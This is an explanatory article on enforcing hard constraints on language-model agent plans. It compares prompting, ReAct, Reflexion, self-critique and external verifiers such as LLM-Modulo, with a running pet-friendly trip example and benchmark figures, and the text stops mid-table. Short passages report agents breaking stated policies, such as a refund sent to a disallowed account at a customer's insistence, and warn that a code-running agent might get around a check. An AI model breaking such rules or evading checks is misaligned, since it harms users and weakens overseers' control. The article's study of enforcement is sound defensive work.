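# Enforcing hard constraints on plans made by language model agents: external verifiers compared with prompting and self-reflection

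## What are hard constraints, and what does it mean to enforce one?

A hard constraint is a condition that a plan must meet to be acceptable, such as a spending limit, a safety rule or a company policy. A plan that breaks one is unusable, however good it is otherwise. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to find sequences of actions that reach a goal, have worked on such conditions for decades. People now ask language models to write plans and often to carry them out, but the way these models generate text does not guarantee that a plan will obey its constraints.

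Developers can write the rules into the model's instructions, ask the model to review its own plan, or have software outside the model check or build the plan. How much each option helps depends on the model, the task and the rule, and has changed quickly as models have improved.

### Agents, plans and a trip with a dog

An *agent* is a language model that works towards a goal by choosing actions, often calls to software tools such as a flight search or a payment system. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) stress in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that the model chooses the actions, their order and their number while it runs, so the same agent may act differently each time it does the same task. A *plan* is a sequence of actions, or a schedule, that the agent proposes to reach the goal. Some agents write the whole plan before acting, while others choose each action after seeing the result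 of the last.

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to plan a three-day trip to one city. The flights and room may cost at most $900 in total. The traveller is bringing a dog, so the room's house rules must allow pets. The agent may use only flights from a fixed list, even if a flight number that isn't on it looks plausible. These are hard constraints. The traveller would also like to avoid early departures, which is a *soft constraint* because a plan with a 6 a.m. flight is worse but still valid.

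The example is a simplified version of the tasks in *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,225 travel requests. Its three-day trips also go to a single city, the agent works from a closed database with more than 3.8 million flight entries, and the constraints include a budget and room rules such as "No pets". *TravelPlanner* reserves the term "hard constraint" for what the user explicitly asks for and calls other rules "commonsense constraints", including staying inside the database and never eating at the same restaurant twice. The final pass rate is the share of tasks for which the delivered plan meets every constraint checked in both groups, so both are hard in effect. Whoever writes the rules decides what counts as hard, since plenty of travellers would happily return to a good restaurant.

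Gerevini and Long (2006) formalized the distinction between hard and soft constraints in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*. A valid plan must satisfy every hard constraint, which they call "strong". It may violate soft constraints, but each violation adds a numerical penalty, and a plan with a lower total penalty is better. In one of their examples, three preferences have penalties of 10, 5 and 1. A plan that violates the first and third has a total penalty of 11, while a plan that violates the second and third has a total of 6. Both plans are valid, but the second is better.

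A preference with a very large penalty still differs from a hard constraint when no plan satisfies the rule. If the cheapest trip that allows the dog costs $940, which is over budget, a system that treats the budget as a heavily weighted preference returns that trip anyway, while one that treats it as a hard constraint correctly returns no plan.

### How much of the plan a check has to see

The budget is a constraint on the finished plan. If the bookings cost $c_1, \dots, c_n$, the rule is $c_1 + \dots + c_n \le 900$, so checking that a plan obeys it requires the cost of every booking.

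Other constraints apply to a single step. A *precondition* is a condition that must hold when an action happens. For example, the agent can pay for a room only if enough money remains.

Other constraints govern the order of actions. For example, an agent might have to get the traveller's confirmation before it pays for anything. Both actions are allowed, but paying first violates the constraint. Gerevini and Long provide an operator for this, `sometime-before`, which is true of a plan if, whenever one condition holds, another held at some earlier point. They don't allow it in preconditions, which depend only on the state in which the action takes place.

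Agents that act for companies often have to follow rules about the order of their actions. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the example of a shop whose agent must establish who the customer is before doing anything else. Opening an order's details is routine after that step, but doing so earlier would be a privacy breach. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that reads a confidential database and later sends an email outside the company. Inspecting either action alone would reveal nothing wrong.

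In practice, software can often reduce an order rule to a precondition by keeping a small record. If the system stores a yes-or-no value for "the traveller has confirmed this item", then "confirm before paying" becomes "pay only if the value is yes". Kaptein and colleagues recommend compact records of this kind over rereading the agent's whole history at each step. The same trick works for the budget, with a running balance. Because prices are never negative, the balance stays at or above zero after every payment exactly when the total is within the limit. (With refunds the equivalence would fail, and the running check would be stricter than the rule.)

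### Checking a plan by hand

Before a program can check any of this, someone has to write the rules unambiguously. Planning researchers usually use the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, which Drew McDermott released in 1998. A PDDL *domain* describes the available actions, each with its preconditions and its *effects*, the facts it makes true or false. A separate *problem* lists the objects, the facts that are true at the start, and the goal. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2011) sets out how actions can test and change numbers, which the budget requires.

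For the trip, an action for paying could look like this:

```
(:action pay
  :parameters (?x - item)
  :precondition (and (permitted ?x)
                     (confirmed ?x)
                     (>= (money-left) (price ?x)))
  :effect (and (paid ?x)
               (decrease (money-left) (price ?x))))
```

The symbol `?x` stands for any item the agent might buy. The predicate `permitted` is true of flights on the list and of rooms that accept dogs, and `confirmed` is true of items the traveller has approved. The comparison sign comes before the two numbers it compares.

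A plan might have three steps: pay for the outbound flight ($210), pay for the room ($420), and pay for the return flight ($240). The starting budget is $900, the traveller has confirmed all three items, and the goal is to have paid for all three.

| Step | Permitted? | Confirmed? | Enough money? | Money left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay outbound flight | Yes, on the list | Yes | 900 ≥ 210 | $690 |
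| Pay room | Yes, accepts dogs | Yes | 690 ≥ 420 | $270 |
| Pay return flight | Yes, on the list | Yes | 270 ≥ 240 | $30 |

The plan is valid because every precondition holds when its action is taken and the goal holds at the end. If the agent chose a $290 return flight instead, the third step would fail because only $270 would remain. That flight is on the list, and the agent could have afforded it with a cheaper room, so the step that fails is not necessarily the one to change. If the traveller had not confirmed the room, the plan would fail at step two, regardless of the prices.

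A plan $a_1, \dots, a_n$ is valid if the preconditions of each action $a_i$ hold in $s_{i-1}$ and the goal holds in $s_n$, where $s_0$ is the starting situation and $s_i$ is the situation after $a_i$. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) uses a program called VAL to check this for PDDL plans, which takes a single pass through the plan.

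### Four places where a constraint can act

The simplest place to state a constraint is the prompt. The developer adds a sentence such as "spend no more than $900 in total" and the model reads it along with the request. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) goes further and spells out every precondition of a block-stacking puzzle in plain English, for instance that the player can pick up a block only with an empty hand. The model then has all the information it needs, but it may not use it correctly, and with prompting alone no later step checks the result.

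A constraint can also be applied through *self-critique*, in which the model checks its own plan for errors without any outside information. For the trip, it would add up the prices again and reread the room's house rules. This may well catch an arithmetic mistake, but the model has the same weaknesses when it checks the plan as when it wrote it.

An *external verifier* is software outside the generating model that accepts or rejects a plan or an action. For the budget, it is a few lines of code that sum the prices. A verifier can check a finished plan before anyone receives it, or act as a *gate*, a fixed program check that runs before each of the agent's actions takes effect and can block that action. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a bank of verifiers, called critics. Hard critics test correctness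 and soft critics judge style, and the system releases a plan only once all the hard critics accept it. After a rejection, the model can try again.

Finally, a *solver* can build the plan. A person or a model translates the request into formal constraints, and a program searches for a plan that satisfies them. The `pay` action above could be used for this as well as for checking. The language model may write the translation but not the plan. If it enters a budget of 9000 instead of 900, the solver may produce a trip the traveller cannot afford. Kambhampati and colleagues prefer checking to solving for most real problems, because solvers restrict what a user can express and their searches can take very long. They concede that a solver can be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems that fit it.

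These designs differ in who certifies that the final answer is correct. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) raises this question. Nobody certifies the answer when the model is only prompted, while in self-critique the model certifies its own answer. When the design uses a verifier or a solver, a program does it by applying the same test every time.

### Influencing a model and enforcing a rule

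Kaptein and colleagues describe a prompt as shifting the probabilities of the paths an agent might take. Bad paths become less likely, but all of them remain possible.

Including a policy in the prompt can greatly reduce violations. In *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 carried out at least one forbidden call in 98.5% of episodes without the policy in its prompt, and in 14.8% with it. The requests were designed to induce violations, so neither figure estimates the rate in ordinary use. The size of the effect also depends on what information the model has. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports a test in which the prompt contained the organisation's rules but not the facts needed to apply them, and violations in risky cases fell only from 95.3% to 40.7%.

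Better models and prompts can greatly reduce violation rates. But at one violation per thousand plans, a service that issues ten thousand plans a day still issues about ten bad ones. That might matter for payments, though it hardly matters for a restaurant rule.

Enforcing a hard constraint means that no plan or action that fails the check gets through. Stating the rule in a prompt does not guarantee this. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions an agent receives before any conversation, required refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still tried to send a refund to a different account when a customer insisted. Their system, Agent-C, checks each proposed tool call against the formal rule and the record of earlier calls before letting it run. On customer-service tasks in late 2025, it raised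 conformance with the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The 100% follows from the design, because a call that breaks an encoded rule cannot run, while the lower rates are measurements that could change in a later test. The design does not guarantee that the agent still completes useful work, but the share of tasks done successfully and within policy also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

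*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) calls this a different kind of guarantee from the one a stronger model offers. *Steering Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, likewise says that "an instruction is the wrong tool" for things that must never happen, and advises developers to use permissions or *hooks* instead. Hooks are handlers that the surrounding software triggers at set moments, such as before a tool call. Some hooks pass the decision to another language model. Such a hook always runs, but its verdict still depends on that model's judgement.

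The guarantee holds only if every action must pass the check before it takes effect. Checking the logs afterwards can detect a violation but not prevent it. Kaptein and colleagues count it as voluntary compliance if the agent calls the verifier only when it chooses to, and they warn that an agent able to write and run its own code might find a way around the check. Shang and colleagues point out that a program can enforce a rule only if someone has encoded it and the facts it needs are available before the action runs.

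### Sound verifiers and their errors

A *sound verifier* never accepts a plan that breaks the constraints it checks, but it may accept one that breaks other constraints. For example, a program that correctly adds up prices is sound for the budget even if it doesn't check any constraint involving the dog.

Verifiers can err in two directions. A *false acceptance* is approval of an invalid plan, and a *false rejection* is refusal of a valid one. Each rate has its own denominator:

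$$\text{false acceptance rate} = \frac{\text{invalid plans accepted}}{\text{all invalid plans}}, \qquad \text{false rejection rate} = \frac{\text{valid plans rejected}}{\text{all valid plans}}$$

One combined score is not enough to evaluate a verifier, because it can hide how often the verifier accepts invalid plans. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), GPT-4 judged 100 block-stacking plans, and VAL established which were valid. GPT-4 accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans, a false acceptance rate of 84%, and rejected 1 of the 55 valid ones, a false rejection rate of 2%. Its overall accuracy of 61% doesn't show that nearly all its errors were false acceptances, which are the dangerous kind. GPT-4 is long out of date and these numbers are no guide to current models, but overall accuracy combines the two kinds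 of error for any verifier.

A verifier that rejects every plan is sound, because it never accepts an invalid one. Kaptein and colleagues make the same point about a policy engine that blocks every task, which prevents all violations but also gets no work done. A verifier is worth having only if it also rejects few valid plans. Stechly and colleagues use "sound" more broadly than its strict meaning, to describe a program like VAL that accepts valid plans and rejects invalid ones.

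The phrase "false positive" causes confusion because papers use it in opposite senses. For Valmeekam and colleagues, and for *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026), a false positive is an invalid output that the verifier accepts. For Shang and colleagues, whose guard looks for violations, it is a harmless call that the guard flags. A low false positive rate therefore means that few invalid outputs get through in the planning papers, but that few harmless calls are flagged in the work on guards.

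## How do chain-of-thought, ReAct and Reflexion handle constraints?

Chain-of-thought, ReAct and Reflexion are prompting methods from 2022 and 2023 that change how a model works through a task, and they are still common baselines in research on agents. With chain-of-thought, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. ReAct lets the model call tools between pieces of reasoning, and Reflexion lets it try again after a failure. Each can make a valid plan more likely, but none comes with a fixed check on the finished plan, though Reflexion can include one. Meeting a hard constraint therefore depends heavily on what outside information the model receives and when.

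### Chain-of-thought

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a few worked examples into the prompt. Each example has a question, some reasoning steps and an answer, and the model then answers a new question in the same format. One of their examples is a small plan with a constraint, in which a user asks a robot for something that isn't a fruit. The reasoning steps note that an energy bar isn't a fruit, and the answer lists the robot's actions, from finding the bar to handing it over.

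For the trip with the dog, the developer would paste the flight list, room prices and house rules into the prompt. The model might then write that the outbound flight costs $210 and the room $420, which leaves $270 of the $900 budget. It might add that the $240 return flight fits and that the room accepts dogs, and then give the plan.

In chain-of-thought prompting, the model receives all outside information before it starts writing. If the developer leaves out the flight list, the model can only produce flight numbers from its training data, and its arithmetic may look careful but use a flight that doesn't exist.

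Chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models of the time on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. Wei and colleagues also tried replacing the reasoning with a row of dots, and putting the reasoning after the answer. Neither variant did much better than no reasoning at all with LaMDA 137B or PaLM 540B. The model apparently has to write the intermediate results before it answers, and keeping a running total for a budget requires the same thing.

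Small errors in chain-of-thought reasoning matter more when a plan must satisfy hard constraints, because a single mistake can put the plan over budget. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA 137B's wrong solutions and judged 46% of them almost correct, with only a minor flaw such as a calculation error or one missing step.

In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024), Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested whether worked examples in prompts teach a model a general procedure for planning. They used block-stacking puzzles and models of GPT-4's generation. The examples helped substantially only when they closely matched the type of problem, and the benefit faded as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. Reasoning models have to be tested separately, because developers train them to write long chains of reasoning without any examples in the prompt.

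### ReAct

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lets the model gather information while it reasons. At step $t$ the model sees a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, which contains its actions $a$ and observations $o$ so far. An ordinary agent picks its next action from a set $A$, such as the available tool calls. ReAct enlarges that set to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of all text. Text picked from $L$ is called a *thought*. It changes nothing outside the model and produces no observation, but it stays in the context for later steps.

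On the trip, the cycle could run like this:

1. The model writes a thought: it needs two flights and a room that accepts dogs, for at most $900.
2. It calls the flight search, which returns the listed flights with their prices.
3. It notes that the $210 outbound flight would leave $690.
4. It calls the room search. The cheapest room has the rule "No pets".
5. It rules that room out in a thought and chooses the one for $420, which leaves $270.
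6. It picks the $240 return flight from the earlier results and submits the plan.

The flights, prices and house rules come from outside the model, so it no longer has to remember or invent them. But the search tool lists the $290 return flight as well as the $240 one. Unless the developer adds a check, only the model compares the total with the budget.

Yao and colleagues hand-labelled samples of PaLM-540B's right and wrong answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain-of-thought's failures and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors, including loops in which the model repeated the same thought and action, made up 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% of chain-of-thought's. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. ReAct's overall accuracy was slightly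 lower, at 27.4% against 29.4% for chain-of-thought. Looking things up should help with a rule like "use only listed flights", but it does less for a rule that requires the model to combine facts correctly.

ReAct did better on tasks that required many actions. ALFWorld is a text game in which the player does household jobs such as examining a mug under a desk lamp. PaLM-540B completed 71% of the games with its best ReAct prompt, and 45% with the best prompt that had actions but no thoughts. In WebShop, a simulated shop, the agent must buy a product that matches a request, such as a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140. A purchase counts as a success only if it meets every requirement, so WebShop is the closest of these tests to a set of hard constraints. Adding thoughts raised the success rate from 30.1% to 40.0%, compared with 59.6% for human experts.

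### Do the thoughts cause the gain?

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the usual explanation for ReAct's performance. Based on experiments on tasks such as ALFWorld, it attributes that performance to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the task, rather than to the alternation of thoughts and actions or the specific content of the thoughts. Even trivial changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, made the method perform worse.

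The original results already suggest this sensitivity. Yao and colleagues built six ReAct prompts for each type of ALFWorld task by combining the same three worked examples in different ways, and success ranged from 48% to 71%. Their action-only prompts used the same examples with the thoughts deleted, so resemblance between example and task can't by itself explain the gap between ReAct and action-only prompts for PaLM-540B. Both findings could hold if thoughts help some models, but only when the examples are similar enough to the task. A travel-planning agent whose ReAct prompt keeps it within budget on the developer's test requests may exceed the budget on requests that are worded or structured differently.

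### Reflexion

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) adds a way to learn from failed attempts without retraining the model. An *actor*, which can use chain-of-thought or ReAct, makes an attempt, and an *evaluator* scores it. If the attempt fails, a language model reads the record and the score and writes a short reflection on what went wrong. A memory keeps the last one to three reflections, and the actor starts again with these in its context. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out.

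Suppose the agent's first trip pairs the $420 room with the $290 return flight, which puts it $20 over budget. The evaluator returns "fail". The agent might write in its reflection that the return flight was too expensive to pair with that room, and that it should look for a cheaper one on the next attempt. On the second attempt, it picks the $240 flight.

If the evaluator returns only pass or fail, the model has to guess which rule it broke. It could just as easily decide that the dog was the problem and change the room. The method also assumes that each attempt can start fresh. In the household game, the experimenters reset the environment between attempts. An agent can redraft an itinerary repeatedly before booking, but it can't undo the purchase of a non-refundable flight.

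The evaluator alone determines what outside information Reflexion receives. The evaluator could be a program that adds up the prices, a comparison with a known correct answer, or another call to a language model. Reflexion is a generate-and-test loop with written notes if the evaluator is a program, but it is self-critique if the evaluator is a language model with no outside information. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers no formal guarantee of success.

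### What told the agent that it had failed

The best-known Reflexion results came from tasks with quite different signals:

| Task | Model | What triggered a retry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, ReAct agent | GPT-4 | Comparison with the correct answer | 39% → 51% |
| ALFWorld | GPT-3 | The game's completion signal, plus a fixed rule for spotting stuck attempts | 130 of 134 games completed |
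| HumanEval, Python programs | GPT-4 | Tests written by the model and run on a computer | 80% → 91% |
| MBPP, Python programs | GPT-4 | Tests written by the model and run on a computer | 80% → 77% |

On HotpotQA, the Reflexion agent's answers were checked against an answer key and it retried only the questions it had got wrong, so its score could not fall. An agent planning a traveller's trip has no such key. Written reflections still helped on HotpotQA. In a version of the test that supplied the relevant articles, they added 8 percentage points over simply showing the model its previous attempt. Agents that retried without reflections or earlier attempts solved none of the questions they had first failed.

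In ALFWorld, the game signalled when a task was complete. If it was not, a simple rule triggered a reflection when the agent had repeated an action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions. Shinn and colleagues also tested a GPT model as the judge, but the near-perfect result in the table used the simple rule, across twelve attempts.

The programming tasks fall in between. The model wrote up to six tests for its own program, and a computer ran them. The test results came from outside the model, but how useful they were depended on whether the model had understood the problem when it wrote the tests. On HumanEval, only 1.4% of the programs that passed the model's tests were wrong. On MBPP, 16.3% were wrong, and Reflexion did worse than a single attempt.

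Shinn and colleagues tested the parts of Reflexion separately on 50 hard Rust programming problems, again with GPT-4. A single attempt solved 60%, and so did tests without written reflections. The full method solved 68%, while reflections without tests solved only 52%. They suggest that without tests the agent couldn't tell whether its program was already right, so it kept editing and broke working code. Each 8-point difference amounts to four problems, so the results are suggestive at best, but they give no reason to credit Reflexion's gains to reflection alone. Later experiments on self-critique tested more directly whether a model's own judgement can replace the outside signal.

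Reflexion also failed to help on WebShop, the task with explicit product requirements. Shinn and colleagues tested the agent on 100 shopping requests and stopped after four rounds because it showed no sign of improvement and its reflections weren't useful.

### TravelPlanner in 2024 and 2026

Xie and colleagues included ReAct and Reflexion among the four strategies in their original *TravelPlanner* tests, and found both insufficient for tasks with many constraints. Of the five models tested, GPT-4 had the highest final pass rate, at 0.6%, and the others, including Gemini and Mixtral, completed no tasks. Agents called tools with the wrong arguments, got stuck in loops and invented details, and their actions often didn't match their reasoning. Every task was possible, because annotators had written at least one valid plan for each request and the budget was based on that plan's cost. These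 figures date from February 2024 and are now out of date.

*State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) reran both methods with a newer but lightweight model, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, on the benchmark's 180 validation tasks. The agents had to find the flights, rooms and restaurants themselves with search tools.

| Method | Delivered a plan | Met every commonsense constraint | Met every explicit user constraint | Final pass rate |
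|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 95.0% | 16.1% | 61.7% | 7.2% |
| Reflexion | 100.0% | 26.7% | 55.6% | 12.8% |

The final pass rates correspond to 13 and 23 valid plans. Reflexion's advantage came from the commonsense group, but it satisfied the user's explicit constraints, such as budget and room rules, slightly less often than ReAct did. Xie and colleagues designed the commonsense group to test whether an agent follows sensible rules without explicit instructions, so a low score there partly reflects unstated rules. Stating them would be an easy first fix, but not a complete one, because plans often broke the explicit constraints too. In these reruns, prompting methods that write the whole plan in one pass went over budget on 20–30% of the feasible tasks.

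Jeong and colleagues' own system reached 61.7% with the same model. In general, the agent states a condition that should hold next, acts to make it true, and then checks whether it holds. On *TravelPlanner*, however, ordinary code enforces most of the constraints. Before the model chooses a room, the code removes every option that is missing from the database, breaks a house rule or costs more than the remaining budget. It filters flights and restaurants in a similar way. The model then picks from the options that remain, so in the trip example it would never see the room that bans pets.

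The jump from 7.2% to 61.7% is therefore mainly evidence that outside software helps, and little evidence of better reasoning. The filter is also limited because it checks only whether each choice is affordable now, and the system can't undo earlier choices. An expensive but permitted room can leave too little money for the flight home, and the failures did cluster at hotel selection and return transport.

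### What happens as constraints accumulate

Some decline is inevitable when a plan must satisfy more rules. If a model meets each of $k$ constraints with probability $p$, and the failures are independent, then

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ constraints met}) = p^k$$

A model can meet each constraint fairly reliably and still rarely produce a plan that meets them all. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, ReAct met 78.6% of the commonsense constraints counted one by one, but only 16.1% of its plans met all eight. That is close to the roughly 14.6% expected if each constraint were met independently at that rate ($0.786^8$). For Reflexion, the same calculation gives 17.6%, but 26.7% of its plans met all eight, so its failures were more concentrated in the same plans.

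Bui, Li and Liu (2026), in *HiMAP-Travel*, argue that the model also pays less attention to the constraints stated at the start as search results and reasoning pile up in the context. They call this *constraint drift*. Part of their evidence comes from FlexTravelBench, a variant of *TravelPlanner* in which the user reveals some constraints in later messages. ReAct with GPT-4 passed 29.58% of tasks when the user added a constraint on one part of the trip, such as the cuisine, and 26.25% when the added constraint affected the whole trip, such as the budget. When the user added one of each, the pass rate was 15.34% or 17.20%, depending on the order. The tasks with two added constraints also had an extra round of revision and used a different set of requests, so the extra constraint may not explain the whole drop. These rates also aren't comparable with GPT-4's 0.6% on the original benchmark,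 which had a different setup.

Bui and colleagues also report that ReAct passed 2.1% of *TravelPlanner* requests with five or more constraints, against 36.8% for their own system. They don't name the base model for the ReAct figure or give a matching figure for requests with fewer constraints, so the result can't show whether ReAct's pass rate falls as constraints are added. The comparison is also questionable because elsewhere the paper uses 36.8% for 22 of 60 requests in a "hard" group, defined partly by trip length and number of cities. Only 40 validation requests have five or more constraints.

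The paper's most direct evidence for drift comes from five-day trips, where a sequential baseline agent met the budget constraint 98% of the time on day one, 76% on day three and 42% on day five. This fits the theory, but if the measure counts total spending so far, the rate would tend to fall even without drift, because a plan that is over budget on day three will still be over budget on day five.

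*HiMAP-Travel* gives each day of the trip to a separate agent with its own short context. A shared ledger rejects any selection that would exceed the total budget or repeat a restaurant or attraction. With Qwen3-8B, which Bui and colleagues trained further for this task, the system reached a final pass rate of 52.65% on the 1,000 test requests. The ledger doesn't check house rules such as "No pets", which are left to the model. On the validation tasks, the system avoided repeated attractions in every plan but satisfied house rules in only about 33% of cases.

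## How does an external verifier work with a language model?

An external verifier needs only the finished plan, so developers can attach one to almost any language model. The model proposes a plan, a program accepts or rejects it, and the model tries again after a rejection. The best-known version of this generate-and-test loop for planning is LLM-Modulo, which Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024.

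### The loop, step by step

Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, implemented the loop roughly like this:

```
prompt = request + background data + required format
repeat up to 10 times:
    plan   = model(prompt)
    errors = format_check(plan)
    if no errors:
        errors = everything the constraint checks find
    if no errors:
        return plan
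    prompt = original prompt + rejected plan + errors
return "no plan found"
```

The format check comes first because the other checks read the plan as structured data. If a booking has no price field, there is nothing to add up. The last line of the loop builds the back-prompt, which combines the faults from all the checks into one message. Kambhampati and colleagues allow this message to be anything from a bare "try again" to a full list of faults, and some checks could even suggest a repair. (How much the extra detail helps is a separate question.)

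People take part before the loop starts but not during the retries. An expert helps write the checks once for each kind of task, and the user fills in whatever is missing from the request. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the retries partly to save people's time and partly to avoid the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Similarly, someone who keeps prompting a model until the plan looks right may be supplying the answer.

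Suppose the $900 trip with the dog goes through this loop:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound flight | $210 | $210 |
| Room | $410, "No pets" | $420, accepts dogs |
| Return flight | $290 | $240 |
| Format correct? | Yes | Yes |
| Flights on the list? | Yes | Yes |
| Total within $900? | **No, $910** | Yes, $870 |
| Room accepts dogs? | **No** | Yes |

After round 1, the back-prompt lists both faults. Fixing only one would not be enough, because the $420 room with the old return flight would cost $920, and changing only the flight would leave the pet rule broken. In round 2 the model changes both the room and the flight, every check passes, and the system releases the plan. The checks did not need a correct trip for comparison, whereas the Reflexion agents on HotpotQA relied on an answer key.

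Real back-prompts are similar. In one example from Gundawar and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini planned a three-day trip to Myrtle Beach on a $1,400 budget. It picked a room that broke the minimum-stay rule and a day-three breakfast that was invalid or missing from the data. The back-prompt listed both errors.

### What the loop guarantees

The argument for the guarantee is short. Let $C_1, \dots, C_m$ be the constraints, and let $V_j$ be the check for $C_j$. If $V_j$ is sound, it accepts a plan $p$ only when $p$ satisfies $C_j$. The loop releases $p$ only when every check accepts it, so

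$$p \text{ is released} \;\Rightarrow\; V_1, \dots, V_m \text{ all accept } p \;\Rightarrow\; p \text{ satisfies } C_1, \dots, C_m$$

The verifier's guarantee doesn't depend on the model. If a developer replaced the model with a random text generator, any plan that passed the verifier would still satisfy the checked constraints. Adding another check can't weaken the guarantee, because it can only cause more rejections. This is why Kambhampati and colleagues allow a language model to act as a soft critic.

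The guarantee applies to the exact plan that the program checked. In many systems, a language model translates the request or the plan into a formal version for the program, then puts the result into words for the user. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) treats these two translations as separate sources of error. The program's verdict can be correct for the formal version even if that version misstates the request or the final wording misstates the result. For example, the program might approve the $420 room while the model's message to the traveller names the $410 one. Sending the traveller the checked data directly would avoid this second kind of error.

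### What it does not promise

The loop may never find a plan. It is *complete* only if the model eventually proposes a valid plan whenever one exists, and the argument above does not show that it will. In early experiments that Kambhampati and colleagues summarise, a language model with VAL as its verifier solved 82% of block-stacking problems within 15 rounds, and 70% of problems in a logistics domain. It solved only about 10% of block-stacking problems with obscured names, because the model rarely proposed plausible candidates. The few plans it did return were still valid according to VAL.

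Running out of attempts also doesn't prove that the task is impossible. The verifier may have rejected all ten plans because even the cheapest trip that allows the dog costs $940, which is over budget, or because the model never proposed an $870 trip that meets every constraint.

Finally, the guarantee covers only the constraints that someone thought to check. In the example, the room accepts dogs, but the airline may not. *UPPAAi* (2026) makes the general point that such a loop is only as strong as its verifier. Its own verifier is a model checker, a program that exhaustively examines the possible behaviour of a formally described system. The language model writes that description and can get it wrong, in which case even a flawless check applies to the wrong system.

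### Why checking can be easier than planning

For some tasks, a program can reliably check plans even though no program can reliably find them quickly. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, helps explain why.

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied a simple form of classical planning in which every condition is true or false, the starting situation is fully known, and each action has a fixed effect. A program can check such a plan in a single pass, as VAL does. With $n$ conditions, checking a plan of $L$ steps takes time at most proportional to $L \times n$, because each step takes time at most proportional to $n$. A 20-step plan with 30 conditions needs at most 600 precondition tests.

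Finding a plan can be much harder, since 30 conditions allow more than a billion ($2^{30}$) different situations. Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan exists is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Researchers generally assume that no such method exists, though Bylander notes that this was unproven.

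Bylander's proof turns the computation of any Turing machine (a simple abstract computer) with limited memory into a planning problem. The conditions record the contents of the machine's memory, and each step of the machine becomes a few actions. A plan exists exactly when the machine would accept its input, so a planner that could always quickly determine whether a plan exists could also quickly answer any question that such a machine can settle. The result holds even when each action has only two preconditions and two effects. According to *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS$_{1}^{1}$* (2026), later work showed that it also holds with two preconditions and one effect.

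Checking a plan takes little computation relative to its length, but even the shortest plan can be exponentially long. That hardly matters here, since a program can easily check any plan short enough for a language model to write out. PSPACE-completeness also describes only the worst case. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) points out that many planning systems work well in practice, and some familiar problems are easy. For example, if the plan needn't be short, any block-stacking problem can be solved by putting every block on the table and then building the stacks from the bottom up.

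Travel planning is closer to scheduling, which Gundawar and colleagues describe as generally NP-complete. NP-complete problems are thought to be easier than PSPACE-complete ones, but their solutions are still harder to find than to check. Adding a dinner chosen from 50 restaurants multiplies the number of possible trips by 50 but adds only one price to the budget check.

The language model still has to find a valid plan, and none of this makes that easy. The complexity argument explains why a program can often check a plan reliably with little computation, but it doesn't show that the model will find a valid plan within ten attempts. The argument also applies only to programs that go through every step, so it doesn't show that a language model will be better at checking plans than at writing them.

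### Ten rounds on four scheduling tasks

LLM-Modulo began as a proposal with two small case studies. In November 2024, Gundawar and colleagues tested it more thoroughly on the 180 validation requests from *TravelPlanner* and on three tasks from another benchmark, Natural Plan. In Trip Planning, the model must find a route through three to ten European cities using direct flights. In Meeting Planning, it plans a day to meet as many friends as possible, and in Calendar Scheduling, it finds a meeting time that suits everyone. The prompts contained all the necessary data, so the models did not have to search for it.

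The table compares a single direct answer with up to ten rounds of the loop:

| Task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 2.8% → 15.0% | 8.3% → 23.9% | 4.4% → 25.0% |
| Trip Planning | 6.2% → 12.1% | 3.4% → 40.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% |
| Meeting Planning | 32.8% → 51.9% | 49.1% → 59.8% | 57.1% → 69.5% |
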